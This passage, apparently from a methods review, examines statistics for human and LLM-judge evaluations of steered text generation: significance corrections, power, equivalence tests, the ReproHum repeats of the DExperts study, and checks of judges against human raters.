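|---|---|---|---|
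| GPT-2 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| PPLM | < 0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.31 |
| GeDi | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| DAPT | 0.16 | 0.002 (DExperts worse) | 0.075 (DExperts worse) |

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. Three results pass: DExperts' lower toxicity than GPT-2 and PPLM, and its lower fluency than DAPT. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on until one fails. It is never stricter than Bonferroni, and here it keeps the same three results. DExperts' advantages over GeDi in fluency and topicality no longer count as established. With a design effect of 2, only the toxicity result against GPT-2 clearly passes.

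Whether the correction is needed depends on the claim. "DExperts beats at least one baseline" needs it, because any one of several comparisons could succeed by chance. "DExperts is less toxic than every baseline" requires all four toxicity results to be real, so each can be tested at the ordinary 0.05 threshold. Two of them fail, so the claim is not supported. A researcher can also avoid most of the problem by naming one main comparison before collecting data, such as toxicity against the unsteered model, and presenting the other eleven as exploratory.

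### Ranking many methods

A study of many methods produces a long list of win differences, which doesn't amount to a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model gives each method i a single strength βᵢ and assumes

P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / ( exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ) )

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two chatbots' answers, ranks models with a variant of this method, according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025). Davidson's model is the same but allows ties.

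The model can also estimate the result of a comparison that nobody made. On toxicity, raters preferred DExperts to GPT-2 by 21 to 11 and to GeDi by 20 to 16. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 1.91/1.25 ≈ 1.53, so GeDi should beat GPT-2 in about 60% of decisive votes. The 95% interval for that figure is roughly 51% to 69%, which is wider than for a direct comparison of the same size because it includes the errors of both comparisons.

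The Bradley-Terry estimate also assumes that all methods can be placed on one line, so it can't represent a case in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such a loop couldn't appear in the DExperts data because every pairing included DExperts. A few direct comparisons between the baselines would have provided a check. The estimated strengths apply only to the study's mixture of prompts, and one number per method can't show that the order of GeDi and DExperts differs between toxic and non-toxic prompts.

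Rankings of systems stabilise with fewer judgements than the scores used to produce them. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared speech synthesis systems for Indian languages and reduced the number of raters to see when the ranking changed. With five systems, about 200 raters were enough for a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all raters, but the scores of neighbouring systems remained uncertain. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov, 2025) found in experiments on real and synthetic data that more judgements are needed when there are ties.

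### How many judgements a study needs

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If a fraction p of decisive votes truly favour method A, the number of decisive votes needed for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold is approximately

n = ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)) )² / (p − 0.5)²

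Detecting a 60:40 preference takes about 194 decisive votes (votes that are not ties), and detecting a 55:45 preference takes about 782. Halving the distance from 50:50 roughly quadruples the number. When 65% of answers are ties, the totals rise to about 550 and 2,200 independent judgements.

Those two cases correspond to win differences of 7 and 3.5 points. The second is about the size of DExperts' toxicity leads over GeDi and DAPT. If the true lead is 3.5 points, a study with 720 independent judgements has only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The non-significant results for GeDi and DAPT are therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally toxic.

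The usual study is even smaller. A common design has three raters judge each of 100 items, which gives 300 judgements. About 105 of these would be decisive at this tie rate.

| Correlation between raters of the same pair | Power at 60:40 | Power at 55:45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 14% |
| 1 | 21% | 8% |

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 300 independent judgements and 65% ties, an observed lead has to exceed about 6.7 points to be significant. If the true lead is 3.5 points, every significant result in the right direction will be at least 1.9 times the true lead. Journals and conferences tend to prefer significant results, so readers are more likely to see the exaggerated ones. Card and colleagues warn of this exaggeration and of the smaller risk that a significant result is in the wrong direction.

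Card and colleagues surveyed papers from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. Of the 97 experiments with human evaluation, 24% reported a significance test. Among the experiments that used rating scales, 69% tested 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. To estimate the power of such designs, Card and colleagues simulated studies using the variation between raters and between items in several large public datasets. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, a study with 100 items and three raters had too little power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

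On a five-point scale, that is 0.8 points. Zhong and colleagues used the same design, with three annotators and 100 texts, and found a fluency gap of 0.42 between DExperts and GeDi. Their raters may have been more consistent than those in the simulation, but a reader can't tell from the averages.

Later work has found much the same. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a survey in which only 23% of papers on text generation reported a statistical analysis. It adds that better models make the problem worse, because their outputs differ less often and more subtly. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimated that separating nearly level pairs of chatbots in Chatbot Arena would take thousands of judgements, whether the analysis dropped ties or split them. Ties were most common in these close pairs, but their median rate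 was 21%, far below the 62% to 69% in the DExperts toxicity data.

Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, had unusually good data from two years of work at Microsoft, with 4,004 comparisons of translation systems and about 1,200 ratings per comparison on a 100-point scale. Even so, for most of the language pairs they list, fewer than half of the comparisons reached significance. From English to French, the evaluations could reliably detect only differences of 3.8 points or more, but the median difference between systems was 1.2. They estimate that Microsoft would have needed at least twice as many judgements for half of the past comparisons to reach significance reliably.

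They also tested interim testing as a way to save money. The researcher decides in advance to analyse the data at a few fixed points, applies a stricter significance threshold at each, and stops early if the result is clear. With three times the usual budget, this was up to 27% more efficient. Without the stricter thresholds, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would produce many false positives.

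A researcher can do a power analysis before recruiting anyone. Card and colleagues recommend doing this by simulation. For a steering study, the researcher would choose plausible shares for A, B and tie, add variation between prompts and between raters, and simulate a thousand studies, analysing each one exactly as planned for the real data. The power is the share of simulated studies that give a significant result in the right direction. A small pilot gives a reasonable guess at the tie rate, but its estimate of the true difference is too uncertain to use in the simulation. It is better to use the smallest difference that would matter to someone using the method.

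If the budget is already fixed, researchers can instead calculate the smallest difference the study could detect, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposes for automatic evaluations. With 80% power, this is about 2.8 standard errors. For 720 judgements with 65% ties, it is 6 points if the judgements are independent and nearly 9 if the design effect is 2. A researcher who expects a lead of 4 points would therefore know in advance that the study will probably not detect it.

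Cost is a weak reason for collecting too few judgements in this field, because the texts are only one sentence long. At 11 cents a pair, 2,200 judgements cost about $240 before platform fees. If riskier prompts reduced ties to 30%, detecting a 60:40 preference would take about 280 judgements instead of 550.

### Claims of equal fluency

Liu and colleagues described DExperts and GPT-2 as equally fluent. Raters favoured each method in 30% of judgements, so d is exactly zero. Its 95% interval runs from −5.7 to +5.7 points if all 720 judgements are treated as independent, and from about −14 to +14 if only the 120 prompts are. The data are therefore compatible with either a noticeable loss or gain in fluency.

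A non-significant difference is even weaker evidence of equality in a small study, because small studies rarely find significant differences. If a non-significant result were enough to claim equal fluency, researchers could support the claim more easily by recruiting fewer raters.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter, and then tests two hypotheses: that A is worse by at least the margin, and that A is better by at least the margin. If the data reject both at the 0.05 level, the methods count as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. For DExperts and GPT-2 on fluency:

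| Effective sample size | 90% interval for d | Equivalent within 5 points | Equivalent within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | −4.7 to +4.7 | Yes, barely | Yes |
| 360 | −6.7 to +6.7 | No | Yes |
| 120 | −11.6 to +11.6 | No | No |

The interval may fall within the margin only because of rounding, since an unrounded d of 1 point would push it past. The claim of equal fluency is reasonable if a 10-point difference is unimportant and the judgements are not too strongly correlated. Showing equivalence within 5 points with 80% power would take about 2,050 independent judgements, even if the methods were exactly equal.

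The researcher has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the data, based on what matters to readers or developers. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* did not set its margin this way. It found no significant difference between two ways of asking a question, then ran an unplanned equivalence test with a margin calculated from its final sample size. Such a margin reflects what the study was able to detect, and a smaller study would have had a wider one.

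Detoxification methods usually don't need a test of full equivalence, because a gain in fluency is not a problem. It is enough to rule out a loss larger than the margin. This one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, needs about 1,500 independent judgements for a 5-point margin. DExperts would fail it against DAPT on fluency, where its estimated loss is 9 points.

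## Repeating a study with new raters

In 2024 two laboratories repeated the DExperts evaluation with new raters and the original 960 pairs of texts. One concluded that the evaluation "can be considered reproducible", and the other was "not able to reproduce" its results.

Both laboratories took part in ReproHum, a project in which more than 20 research groups repeated published human evaluations of language technology. Some of its organisers had argued in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) that an evaluation should support the same conclusions when repeated, and that researchers almost never check whether it does. ReproHum gave each experiment to two laboratories and told them not to discuss it with each other. The laboratories also couldn't contact the original researchers directly, so the project's coordinators collected the missing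 details.

### New raters on another platform

González-Corbelle and colleagues repeated all three questions with 90 raters, who judged 32 pairs each. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, repeated only the fluency question, with 96 raters who judged 30 pairs each. As in the original, three people judged each pair, again giving 720 answers per question for each pairing of methods.

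The repeat study drew its raters from a different population. Liu and colleagues had used Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada with at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. ReproHum required González-Corbelle and colleagues to use Prolific instead. They kept the same approval rate, required more than 200 earlier submissions, and also admitted people from the United Kingdom and Australia.

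The working conditions changed too. The Mechanical Turk workers had chosen how many pairs to judge, whereas each Prolific rater judged a fixed batch. González-Corbelle and colleagues paid £25.28 for a batch because they had allowed four minutes per pair, but most raters finished far sooner. In Dinkar and colleagues' study, a fluency judgement took about 25 seconds.

### Fewer ties and a reversed result

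These are the toxicity results from González-Corbelle and colleagues' repeat, with 95% intervals calculated as before and judgements treated as independent:

| Compared with | DExperts | Equal | Other method | Original win difference | Repeat win difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25% | 55% | 20% | +10 (6 to 14) | +5 (0 to 10) |
| PPLM | 26% | 57% | 17% | +9 (5 to 13) | +9 (4 to 14) |
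| GeDi | 20% | 60% | 20% | +4 (0 to 8) | 0 (−5 to 5) |
| DAPT | 17% | 58% | 25% | +3 (−1 to 7) | −8 (−13 to −3) |

Liu and colleagues found DExperts less toxic than all four alternatives. In the repeat, it was about as toxic as GeDi and more toxic than DAPT. Its lead over GPT-2 was half as large, and the interval barely excluded zero. Only its lead over PPLM was well above zero in both studies.

Ties on toxicity fell from 65.5% to 57.5% on average. González-Corbelle and colleagues suggest that their raters saw clearer differences between the texts. Raters might also have been less willing to answer "equal", but that can't explain the DAPT result by itself. If raters had picked a side at random instead of calling a tie, both methods would have gained about equally, but DAPT gained 10 points and DExperts lost 1.

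According to the abstract of the repeat, raters saw higher quality in DExperts' texts, with less toxicity and better fluency. DExperts' average share of the toxicity judgements rose from 20.5% to 22%, but the other methods' share rose from 14% to 20.5%, so DExperts' average lead fell from 6.5 points to 1.5. When ties become rarer, both sides can win more often, so a rise in one method's share is weak evidence that its lead has grown.

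Some of the other results were steadier. DExperts lost to DAPT on fluency by 9 points in the original and by 11 in the repeat, and both intervals exclude zero, which makes this one of the best-supported findings of the evaluation. But DExperts' 7-point lead over GeDi on topicality became a 6-point deficit in the repeat.

### Agreement on fluency and three further experiments

Dinkar and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each of their 32 batches, and the average was 0.13. With that average, two raters would have given the same answer about 42% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, if the three answers were equally common and all disagreements counted equally.

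Three follow-up experiments used the two batches with the highest agreement and the two with the lowest. In one, 17 more raters judged each batch, bringing the total to 20. In another, the original raters judged the same pairs again after about a month. In the third, raters received a different definition of fluency.

| Batch | Alpha with 3 raters | Alpha with 20 raters | Alpha with the new definition |
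|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | −0.077 | 0.165 | 0.200 |
| 3 | −0.070 | 0.115 | −0.028 |
| 20 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.177 |
| 21 | 0.349 | 0.128 | 0.281 |
| Average | 0.134 | 0.159 | 0.158 |

With 20 raters, the batch that had shown the best agreement showed less agreement than the batch that had shown the worst. Much of the difference between batches was therefore due to chance, and three raters are too few to tell a clear batch from a confusing one. Average agreement barely changed, because adding raters makes the estimate of agreement more precise but doesn't make people agree more.

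The larger group also changed every comparison between methods. DAPT went from less fluent than DExperts to more fluent. Liu and colleagues and González-Corbelle and colleagues also found DAPT more fluent on the full set. Dinkar and colleagues conclude that the original evaluation collected too few ratings. That may be right, but the four batches contain only 120 of the 960 pairs, and only about 30 of those involve DAPT. If the comparison is with the full three-rater run, the change could come from the selection of texts as well as from the extra raters. Twenty raters give a good estimate of which text people prefer in those 30 pairs, but 30 pairs are too few to estimate well which method is more fluent in general.

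Seven of the 12 original raters returned after a month, and the alpha between their new and earlier answers was 0.46. On the same assumptions as above, they repeated about 64% of their answers. People were more consistent with themselves than with one another, so the low agreement can't be due only to random clicking. Either their tastes differed or they understood the question differently. Seven volunteers are a small sample, though, and those who returned may be more careful than those who didn't.

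Dinkar and colleagues meant the new definition to reduce that difference in understanding. The original defined a fluent sentence as "grammatically correct and coherent" and gave three worked examples. In one, the prompt ends with Miller telling somebody something after a driver was stopped for speeding. The instructions listed a continuation about being a *Star Wars* fan as more fluent than one about a motorist who had refused to stop at a red light. Dinkar and colleagues found this counter-intuitive, since the motorist seems closer to the subject of the prompt. In their replacement, they asked raters whether the text was well-formed English or gibberish, and mentioned repetition and "word salad" as faults. They left out the word "coherent" and two of the examples.

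Average agreement was almost the same as with 20 raters and the old definition. The rise from 0.134 therefore looks like ordinary variation from using new raters, and there is no sign that the new wording helped. Grammar may also be the wrong thing to ask about when both texts are mostly grammatical.

### How the two verdicts came about

Dinkar and colleagues ranked the four other methods by how often raters had preferred DExperts to each, once using the original results and once using their own, and compared the two rankings. Spearman's correlation was 0.8, with a p-value of 0.2, and they took the lack of significance to mean that they had not reproduced the results.

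With only four methods, this test could not have produced a p-value below 0.05. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so if the original and new orders were unrelated, a perfect match would have a 1 in 24 chance, as would a perfect reversal. The smallest possible p-value in an exact two-sided test is therefore 2/24, or 0.083. The published p-value of 0.2 comes from an approximation for larger samples, and the exact value for a correlation of 0.8 is 0.33. Five methods would allow a p-value below 0.05, but only if the orders matched perfectly.

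González-Corbelle and colleagues' fluency data have a rank correlation of 1 with the original, but they would also fail an exact test. Their toxicity data have a correlation of 1 too, even though the result against DAPT reversed. Ranking the methods by how often DExperts beat them gives the same order in 2021 and 2024, but that order doesn't show how often the methods beat DExperts.

González-Corbelle and colleagues reached the favourable verdict because they saw no major difference from the original and described the coefficients of variation as moderate. This measure, written CV*, expresses the spread of repeated measurements as a percentage of their average. It comes from work by Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, who adapted ideas from metrology, the science of measurement, so that results from different repeats could be compared on one scale. For n results with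 average x̄,

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / x̄

where s* is the standard deviation, corrected for the tendency of small samples to underestimate it. For two results a and b, s* is 0.886 × |a − b| and the bracket is 1.125. These multiply to 0.997, so CV* is almost exactly the difference between the two results as a percentage of their average.

Raters preferred DExperts to PPLM on fluency in 37% of judgements in the original and 47% in Dinkar and colleagues' repeat. The difference is 10 points and the average is 42, which gives a CV* of about 24. Their table has 0.09:

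| Compared with | Original share | Repeat share | CV* as published | CV* recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30% | 39% | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| DAPT | 26% | 42% | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| PPLM | 37% | 47% | 0.09 | 23.7 |
| GeDi | 36% | 45% | 0.08 | 22.2 |

The two wrong values equal s* for those rows, so somebody probably forgot to divide by the average and convert to a percentage. The error affects the paper's interpretation, which describes considerable variability across the four comparisons, from nearly perfect to poor. After correction, three of the four are similar and only DAPT stands out.

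Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, call values up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and higher ones poor. By that standard, the average for DExperts' fluency shares is good in González-Corbelle and colleagues' repeat (8.7) and at the upper end of medium in Dinkar and colleagues' (29.7). The repeats differed, but by less than the verdicts "reproducible" and "not able to reproduce" suggest. The laboratories used different criteria, and each might well have reached the opposite verdict using the other's.

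A preference result can have a good CV* even when the winner changes. This happened in the toxicity comparison between DExperts and DAPT, where DExperts' share of judgements went from 18% to 17%, for a CV* of 5.7. CV* also depends on the size of the original share. GPT-2's share rose from 11% to 20%, for a CV* of 58, but the same nine-point rise from 60% to 69% would give 14.

### Comparing win differences instead

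A more useful comparison takes the win difference from each run and puts an interval around the change. The variance of the change is the sum of the two runs' variances, so for DAPT on toxicity the standard error is

√(0.021² + 0.024²) ≈ 0.032

and the change of −11 points has a 95% interval from −17 to −5. The same calculation for González-Corbelle and colleagues' other results gives these changes, in percentage points:

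| Question | GPT-2 | PPLM | GeDi | DAPT | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | −5 | 0 | −4 | −11 | about ±6 |
| More fluent | +2 | 0 | −7 | −2 | about ±8 |
| More topical | +4 | −1 | −13 | −5 | about ±8 |

Ten of the twelve changes are within the margin, so the repeat agrees with the original on those comparisons, as far as samples of this size can show. It clearly disagrees on the other two, DAPT on toxicity and GeDi on topicality, where the changes remain significant after Holm's correction for twelve tests.

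These margins assume that judgements are independent. Both runs used the same texts, so chance in the choice of raters can explain a change between them, but chance in the choice of texts can't. A design effect of about 3 in both runs would put the DAPT change within the range of chance, which is conceivable if a few workers with similar tastes did most of the original judging.

A small change between the original study and the repeat does not prove that they agree. The change for PPLM on toxicity is zero, but its interval runs from −6 to +6, so claiming that the result held up would require an equivalence test.

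This table omits Dinkar and colleagues' results because their paper gives numbers only for DExperts' shares and shows ties and losses only in a bar chart. DExperts' share against DAPT rose from 26% to 42%, but the size of its lead also depends on DAPT's share.

Repeating a study with the same pairs tests whether the result holds for new raters, but not whether it holds for other texts. This is a serious gap when 240 random pairs may contain only one or two toxic continuations from DExperts. A researcher could test both by showing new raters half of the original pairs and an equal number of newly generated ones.

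### Other evaluations that laboratories repeated

The DExperts case is fairly typical of ReproHum. Laboratories managed to rerun six evaluations in the project's first phase, and according to Dinkar and colleagues, all six original experiments had major flaws. The organisers first tried to copy every detail of a study, but later gave this up as impossible and argued that a sound evaluation should survive minor differences anyway. That seems right for preference studies, since a developer has little use for a result that holds only on Mechanical Turk.

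Belz and colleagues' 2025 overview covers 26 experiments repeated since 2023, with average CV* values from about 1 to 150. Experiments with more raters tended to have lower values, as did those with three answer options or fewer. The two with the worst values asked raters to count things in a text. Among the seven experiments that had many raters compare texts using a few answer options, the highest CV* across the available runs was 21.99, for DExperts' fluency evaluation.

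These patterns come from a small and varied set of experiments, and some of the low CV* values are partly a result of how they were calculated. An evaluation of paraphrasing systems by Hosking and Lapata used scores from −100 to 100. Its published CV* values match the formula only if 100 is first added to every score, which raises the average and lowers the percentage. With the same adjustment, DExperts' result against DAPT would have a CV* of about 11, even though it reversed from +3 to −8. Both repeats of the paraphrasing study did rank the four systems in the original order, which is a stricter test.

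One of the poorest results came from a study of steered text. August and colleagues used DExperts, GeDi and other methods to control the complexity of machine-written definitions of scientific terms, and two people checked the definitions for factual errors. Both found an error in 67% of DExperts' definitions, 33% of GeDi's and 16% of those from a third method. When two new people repeated the work, the figures were 54%, 51% and 57%. The large difference between methods disappeared, which suggests the original ranking depended heavily on who did the checking.

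Contradictory repeats are common enough that *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines three sets of them. In one set, the original study had three people rank explanations for fact-checking verdicts by how well they covered the important points, and human-written explanations came first. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated the study with three doctoral students and confirmed the order. Another laboratory also used three raters, but they ranked the human-written explanations last.

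Loakman and Lin could investigate further because the original researchers had released their raw ratings. Some of the original raters had judged about 80 items and others only 39, so Loakman and Lin recalculated the original results for the 40 items that their own raters saw. The averages were almost the same. Agreement had been similarly low in the original study (an alpha of 0.27, against 0.35 in the repeat). But the script that turned ratings into scores was missing, and Huidrom and Belz report that the two laboratories calculated different scores for the original study from the same data.

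### What a paper needs to publish

The standard form for recording these details is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, which ReproHum laboratories had to complete before collecting any data. According to *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), each sheet covers one set of comparable systems in one experimental design, which may include several questions for raters. The DExperts toxicity and sentiment evaluations would therefore need separate sheets. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects 20 of the datasheet's questions, including how the researchers chose the texts, what raters saw and the sample's statistical power. Researchers can answer most of them before the study begins, when they can still fix problems.

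For a preference study of steered text, another laboratory would need:

- every prompt and continuation that raters saw, with the method, steering strength and sampling settings behind it
- the full instructions, including definitions and worked examples, and a working copy of the rating page
- the platform, dates, pay, admission rules, number of raters and number of pairs each one judged
- the rule for excluding raters and how many it removed
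- each individual answer, with an anonymous rater code, the pair, the left-right order and the time taken
- the numbers of wins, ties and losses for every question and pairing
- the script that turns the answers into the published results
- the main claim, and how large a change would count against it

Liu and colleagues did better on this list than many. The laboratories received their texts and a template of the rating page, and Dinkar and colleagues mention that the individual answers are public, although the project did not supply them. But Liu and colleagues' paper omits the number of raters and how well they agreed, and it shows the shares only in a chart, which makes the work needlessly harder to repeat. A laboratory that repeated another study in the project had to count pixels in a bar chart to recover the original scores.

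The automatic results need the same care. In *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) reran the automatic scoring of several steering methods. They did not always get the original numbers, and they found that reruns can expose errors in the original work. Researchers also increasingly use human evaluations to check LLM judges, as *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) notes. Individual answers matter most for that purpose, because two sets of raters can produce the same overall preference shares while disagreeing about most of the pairs.

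## Using a language model as judge and checking it against people

Recent steering papers mostly score their texts with an LLM judge and ask people to rate only a sample to check the judge, partly because there are so many texts. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered four diffusion language models, generating 200 texts at each of 20 steering strengths for each of seven combinations of sentiment, topic and style. A method tested on all four models therefore produced 112,000 texts, and one human rating of each at 11 cents would cost over $12,000.

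Multiple-choice questions are an easier test to run, because the researcher only has to measure how much steering raises the probability of the wanted option. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found that this test can mislead. They built steering vectors from questions in which A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected" behaviour, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that controls meaning should push the model towards the new letter for "expected". On average, these vectors pushed the model more towards the old letter, although one model and one other dataset showed the opposite pattern.

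Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy. The refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score a lot but did not make the model refuse more in its free answers. The sycophancy vector did the reverse. Checking a claim about what a steered model writes therefore requires a person or a language model judge to read the text.

### The AxBench scheme

Many of these papers take their scoring scheme from *AxBench*, which puts three questions to the judge in separate calls. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, reprint the prompts:

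| Question | Judge sees | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Text and target concept | Absent | Minimal or awkward | Fully worked in |
| Instruction | Text and instruction | Unrelated | Indirectly related | Clearly related |
| Fluency | Text only | Incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors | Almost perfect |

The score is the same harmonic mean that Yang and colleagues use,

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

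where C, I and F are the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency.

Suppose the instruction is to suggest a weekend dinner and the target concept is fishing. A well-written recipe that never mentions fishing gets 0 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two ratings. The ordinary average would be 1.33, but the single zero makes the score 0, the same as for gibberish. Adding one forced remark about a trawler raises the concept rating to 1 and the score to 1.5. Working the theme in fully raises the score only to 2. The judge's choice between "absent" and "minimal" therefore affects the score three times as much as its choice between "minimal" and "full".

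Which method wins can also depend on the type of average. If method A scores 1, 2 and 2 on each of its ten texts, and method B scores 2, 2 and 2 on seven texts and 0, 2 and 2 on the other three, then B has the higher ordinary average (1.80 against 1.67) but A has the higher harmonic mean (1.50 against 1.40). The harmonic mean suits a developer who needs the concept in every text.

Xenos and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge in this scheme, while Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the concept rating. One model may give lower scores to the same text than the other, so it is safer not to compare scores across papers.

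*AxBench* also included a small human check, in which five people rated 30 generations each. The correlation was 0.57 between different people's ratings and 0.58 between the judge's ratings and people's. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but the small sample makes this estimate imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.58 runs from 0.28 to 0.78 if all five people rated the same 30 texts, and from 0.46 to 0.68 if they rated 150 different ones. The number of different texts seems to have been closer to 30, because people's ratings can only be correlated on texts they share.

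Matching the agreement between people is also a modest standard, because individual ratings are very noisy. A judge that always gave the average opinion of many readers would correlate at about √0.57 ≈ 0.75 with a single reader's ratings. If the 0.58 was measured against individual raters, the judge falls well short of that.

### Five human checks compared

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate both pictures and text, and tested whether a steering vector built from one also works on the other. Their judge compared a steered output with an unsteered one and picked which showed more of a property, such as happiness, instead of rating a single output.

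| Study | What people rated | Raters | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* | 30 texts each | 5 | Correlation 0.58 |
| Xenos and colleagues | 296 texts from five methods | 23 | Rank correlation 0.55 on concept, 0.55 on instruction, 0.19 on fluency; same order of methods |
| Zeng and colleagues | 320 pairs, half of them images | 3 reviews per pair | Kappa 0.62 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 100 texts | 2 of the authors | 73% on a five-point fluency scale |
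| Gao and colleagues | 180 texts | 2, plus an adjudicator | Correlation 0.93, weighted kappa 0.93 |

All five studies test whether the judge agrees with people on single texts or single pairs. Only Xenos and colleagues also report whether people and the judge rank the methods in the same order, and their averages allow one rough comparison of how large the differences are.

### Agreement on single texts

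Correlations depend on how much the texts differ, so 0.93 does not necessarily show better agreement than 0.58. Suppose half of a set of answers plainly refuse a request and half plainly comply. A judge and a person each pick scores at random, from 8, 9 or 10 for the refusals and from 0, 1 or 2 for the others. Their correlation is 0.96 over the whole set, although it is zero within each half. Gao and colleagues chose their 180 texts to cover three behaviours, two models and every steering strength, so the texts probably differed a lot. They also took the median of three judges, which removes some noise. Their result is good evidence that the judges can recognise a clear change in behaviour, but weaker evidence that they can separate two methods with similar effects.

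Zhou and colleagues needed their judge to make finer distinctions. Their method varies the steering strength over the refinement steps. When they steered one attribute at a time, it beat constant steering on average fluency by 0.09 to 0.17 points on three of the four models, with averages close to 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. In their human check, most disagreements with the judge occurred in the middle of the scale and few at the extremes. This supports using the judge to reject gibberish, but not to rank methods whose average scores differ by a tenth of a point.

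The check was also lenient, because the two authors saw the judge's label and then marked whether they agreed with it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that such a label can bias raters towards it, so it would have been better to rate the texts before seeing the label. The reported agreement between the two authors is about whether the judge was right, not how fluent the text was. Even taken at face value, the result of 73% on 100 texts has a 95% interval from about 64% to 82%.

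In Zeng and colleagues' check, reviewers did the same task as the judge and did not know which output was steered. The kappa of 0.62 means the judge matched the majority of three reviewers about 75% of the time, if A, B and tie were equally common. The figure covers images as well as text, so agreement on text alone could be higher or lower. The judge's prompt also included ten pairs with the reviewers' answers, which helped it match these particular reviewers.

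### Agreement on the ranking and on the size of a difference

Xenos and colleagues propose Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which removes from a steering vector the directions that unrelated concepts share. Their human study compared CCS with three other steering methods and the unsteered model. Each rater scored 17 or 18 texts on three successive screens. On the first, raters saw only the text and scored its fluency. The second added the instruction, and the third replaced the instruction with the concept. Raters could not go back. Before starting, they had to pass two check items. One repeated the same sentence three times, and raters had to give it 0 for fluency.

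People and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order. Two unrelated rankings of five would match once in 120 times, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. But part of the order was easy to predict, because a model that hasn't been steered towards fishing will rarely mention it. The human study also left out prompting, the most important rival. In the paper's automatic results on AxBench, a plain instruction in the prompt scored between 0.97 and 1.05 depending on the model, and CCS scored between 0.78 and 0.86. The study therefore didn't check the judge's scores against people's ratings where they favour prompting for this task.

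People and the judge ranked the methods in the same order but agreed less on the size of the lead. CCS averaged 1.01 with both. The next-best method, Linear-AcT, averaged 0.50 with one and 0.66 with the other, which puts the lead at 0.51 or 0.35.

On single texts, the judge and the human raters agreed least about fluency, with a rank correlation of 0.19. People gave 77% of the texts the top rating of 2, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the judge's stricter standard and to the lack of variation in people's ratings. That can explain only part of it, because the correlation would have been roughly 0.4 if both had ranked the texts in the same order and differed only in how fluent a text had to be to get a 2. The judge and the raters must also have disagreed about which texts were less fluent. Most texts had only one rater, so some of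 that disagreement is probably noise in the human ratings.

Human raters agreed least about concept, the property that steering is meant to change. Two raters gave the same text the same concept rating 54.8% of the time, compared with 71.1% for fluency. Xenos and colleagues also report Gwet's AC2, an agreement measure related to kappa that penalises raters less when nearly all the answers are the same. It was 0.51 for concept and 0.78 for fluency.

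The study also reports wins, ties and losses, but these compare scores from different people, who may differ in strictness. No rater saw two responses to the same instruction, so the results are not preference judgements. CCS won on 58% to 67% of about 57 instructions, depending on the rival. If it won 58% and the rest were split evenly between ties and losses, its win rate would exceed its loss rate by 37 percentage points, with an interval from about 16 to 58.

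For fluency and relevance, the paper reports how often CCS was "equal to or better than" its rivals, which hides the losses. On relevance, CCS was equal to or better than the unsteered model for 59% of instructions, so it was worse for 41%. Ties made up at least 35% of each comparison, so CCS was better for at most 24% and lost by at least 17 percentage points. A caption in the appendix acknowledges that CCS does worse on both properties, but the main text says that it does not severely reduce quality.

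### How a prompt can favour one answer

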